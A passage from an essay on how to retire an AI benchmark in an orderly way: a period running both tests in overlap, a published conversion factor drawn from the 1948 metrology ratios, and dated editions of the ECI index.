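An orderly replacement would start with an announcement, some months ahead, of the date after which the old benchmark would no longer count. Until then, evaluators would run new models on both tests and publish both scores. They would also publish the conversion, its uncertainty and the names of the models used to find it. In the worked example, the conversion is the factor of four in the odds, which is equivalent to the 1948 ratio. Since the conversion may suit some developers' models better than other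 developers' models, evaluators should also report how far individual models depart from it.

The overlap should come early in the new benchmark's life and before the old one has leaked badly. Unlike a comparison of coils, it can't go on as long as evaluators like, because each extra month gives both benchmarks more time to leak.

Metrologists used the 1948 ratios only once, and later corrections applied to the coils and cells rather than the units. The ECI works similarly as long as its two fixed models keep their values and only the other models' values change relative to them. But a reader who finds an old ECI value in an article can't tell whether a later difference reflects a better model or a new fit. Dated editions that keep the old values on record would solve that problem with almost no extra work.
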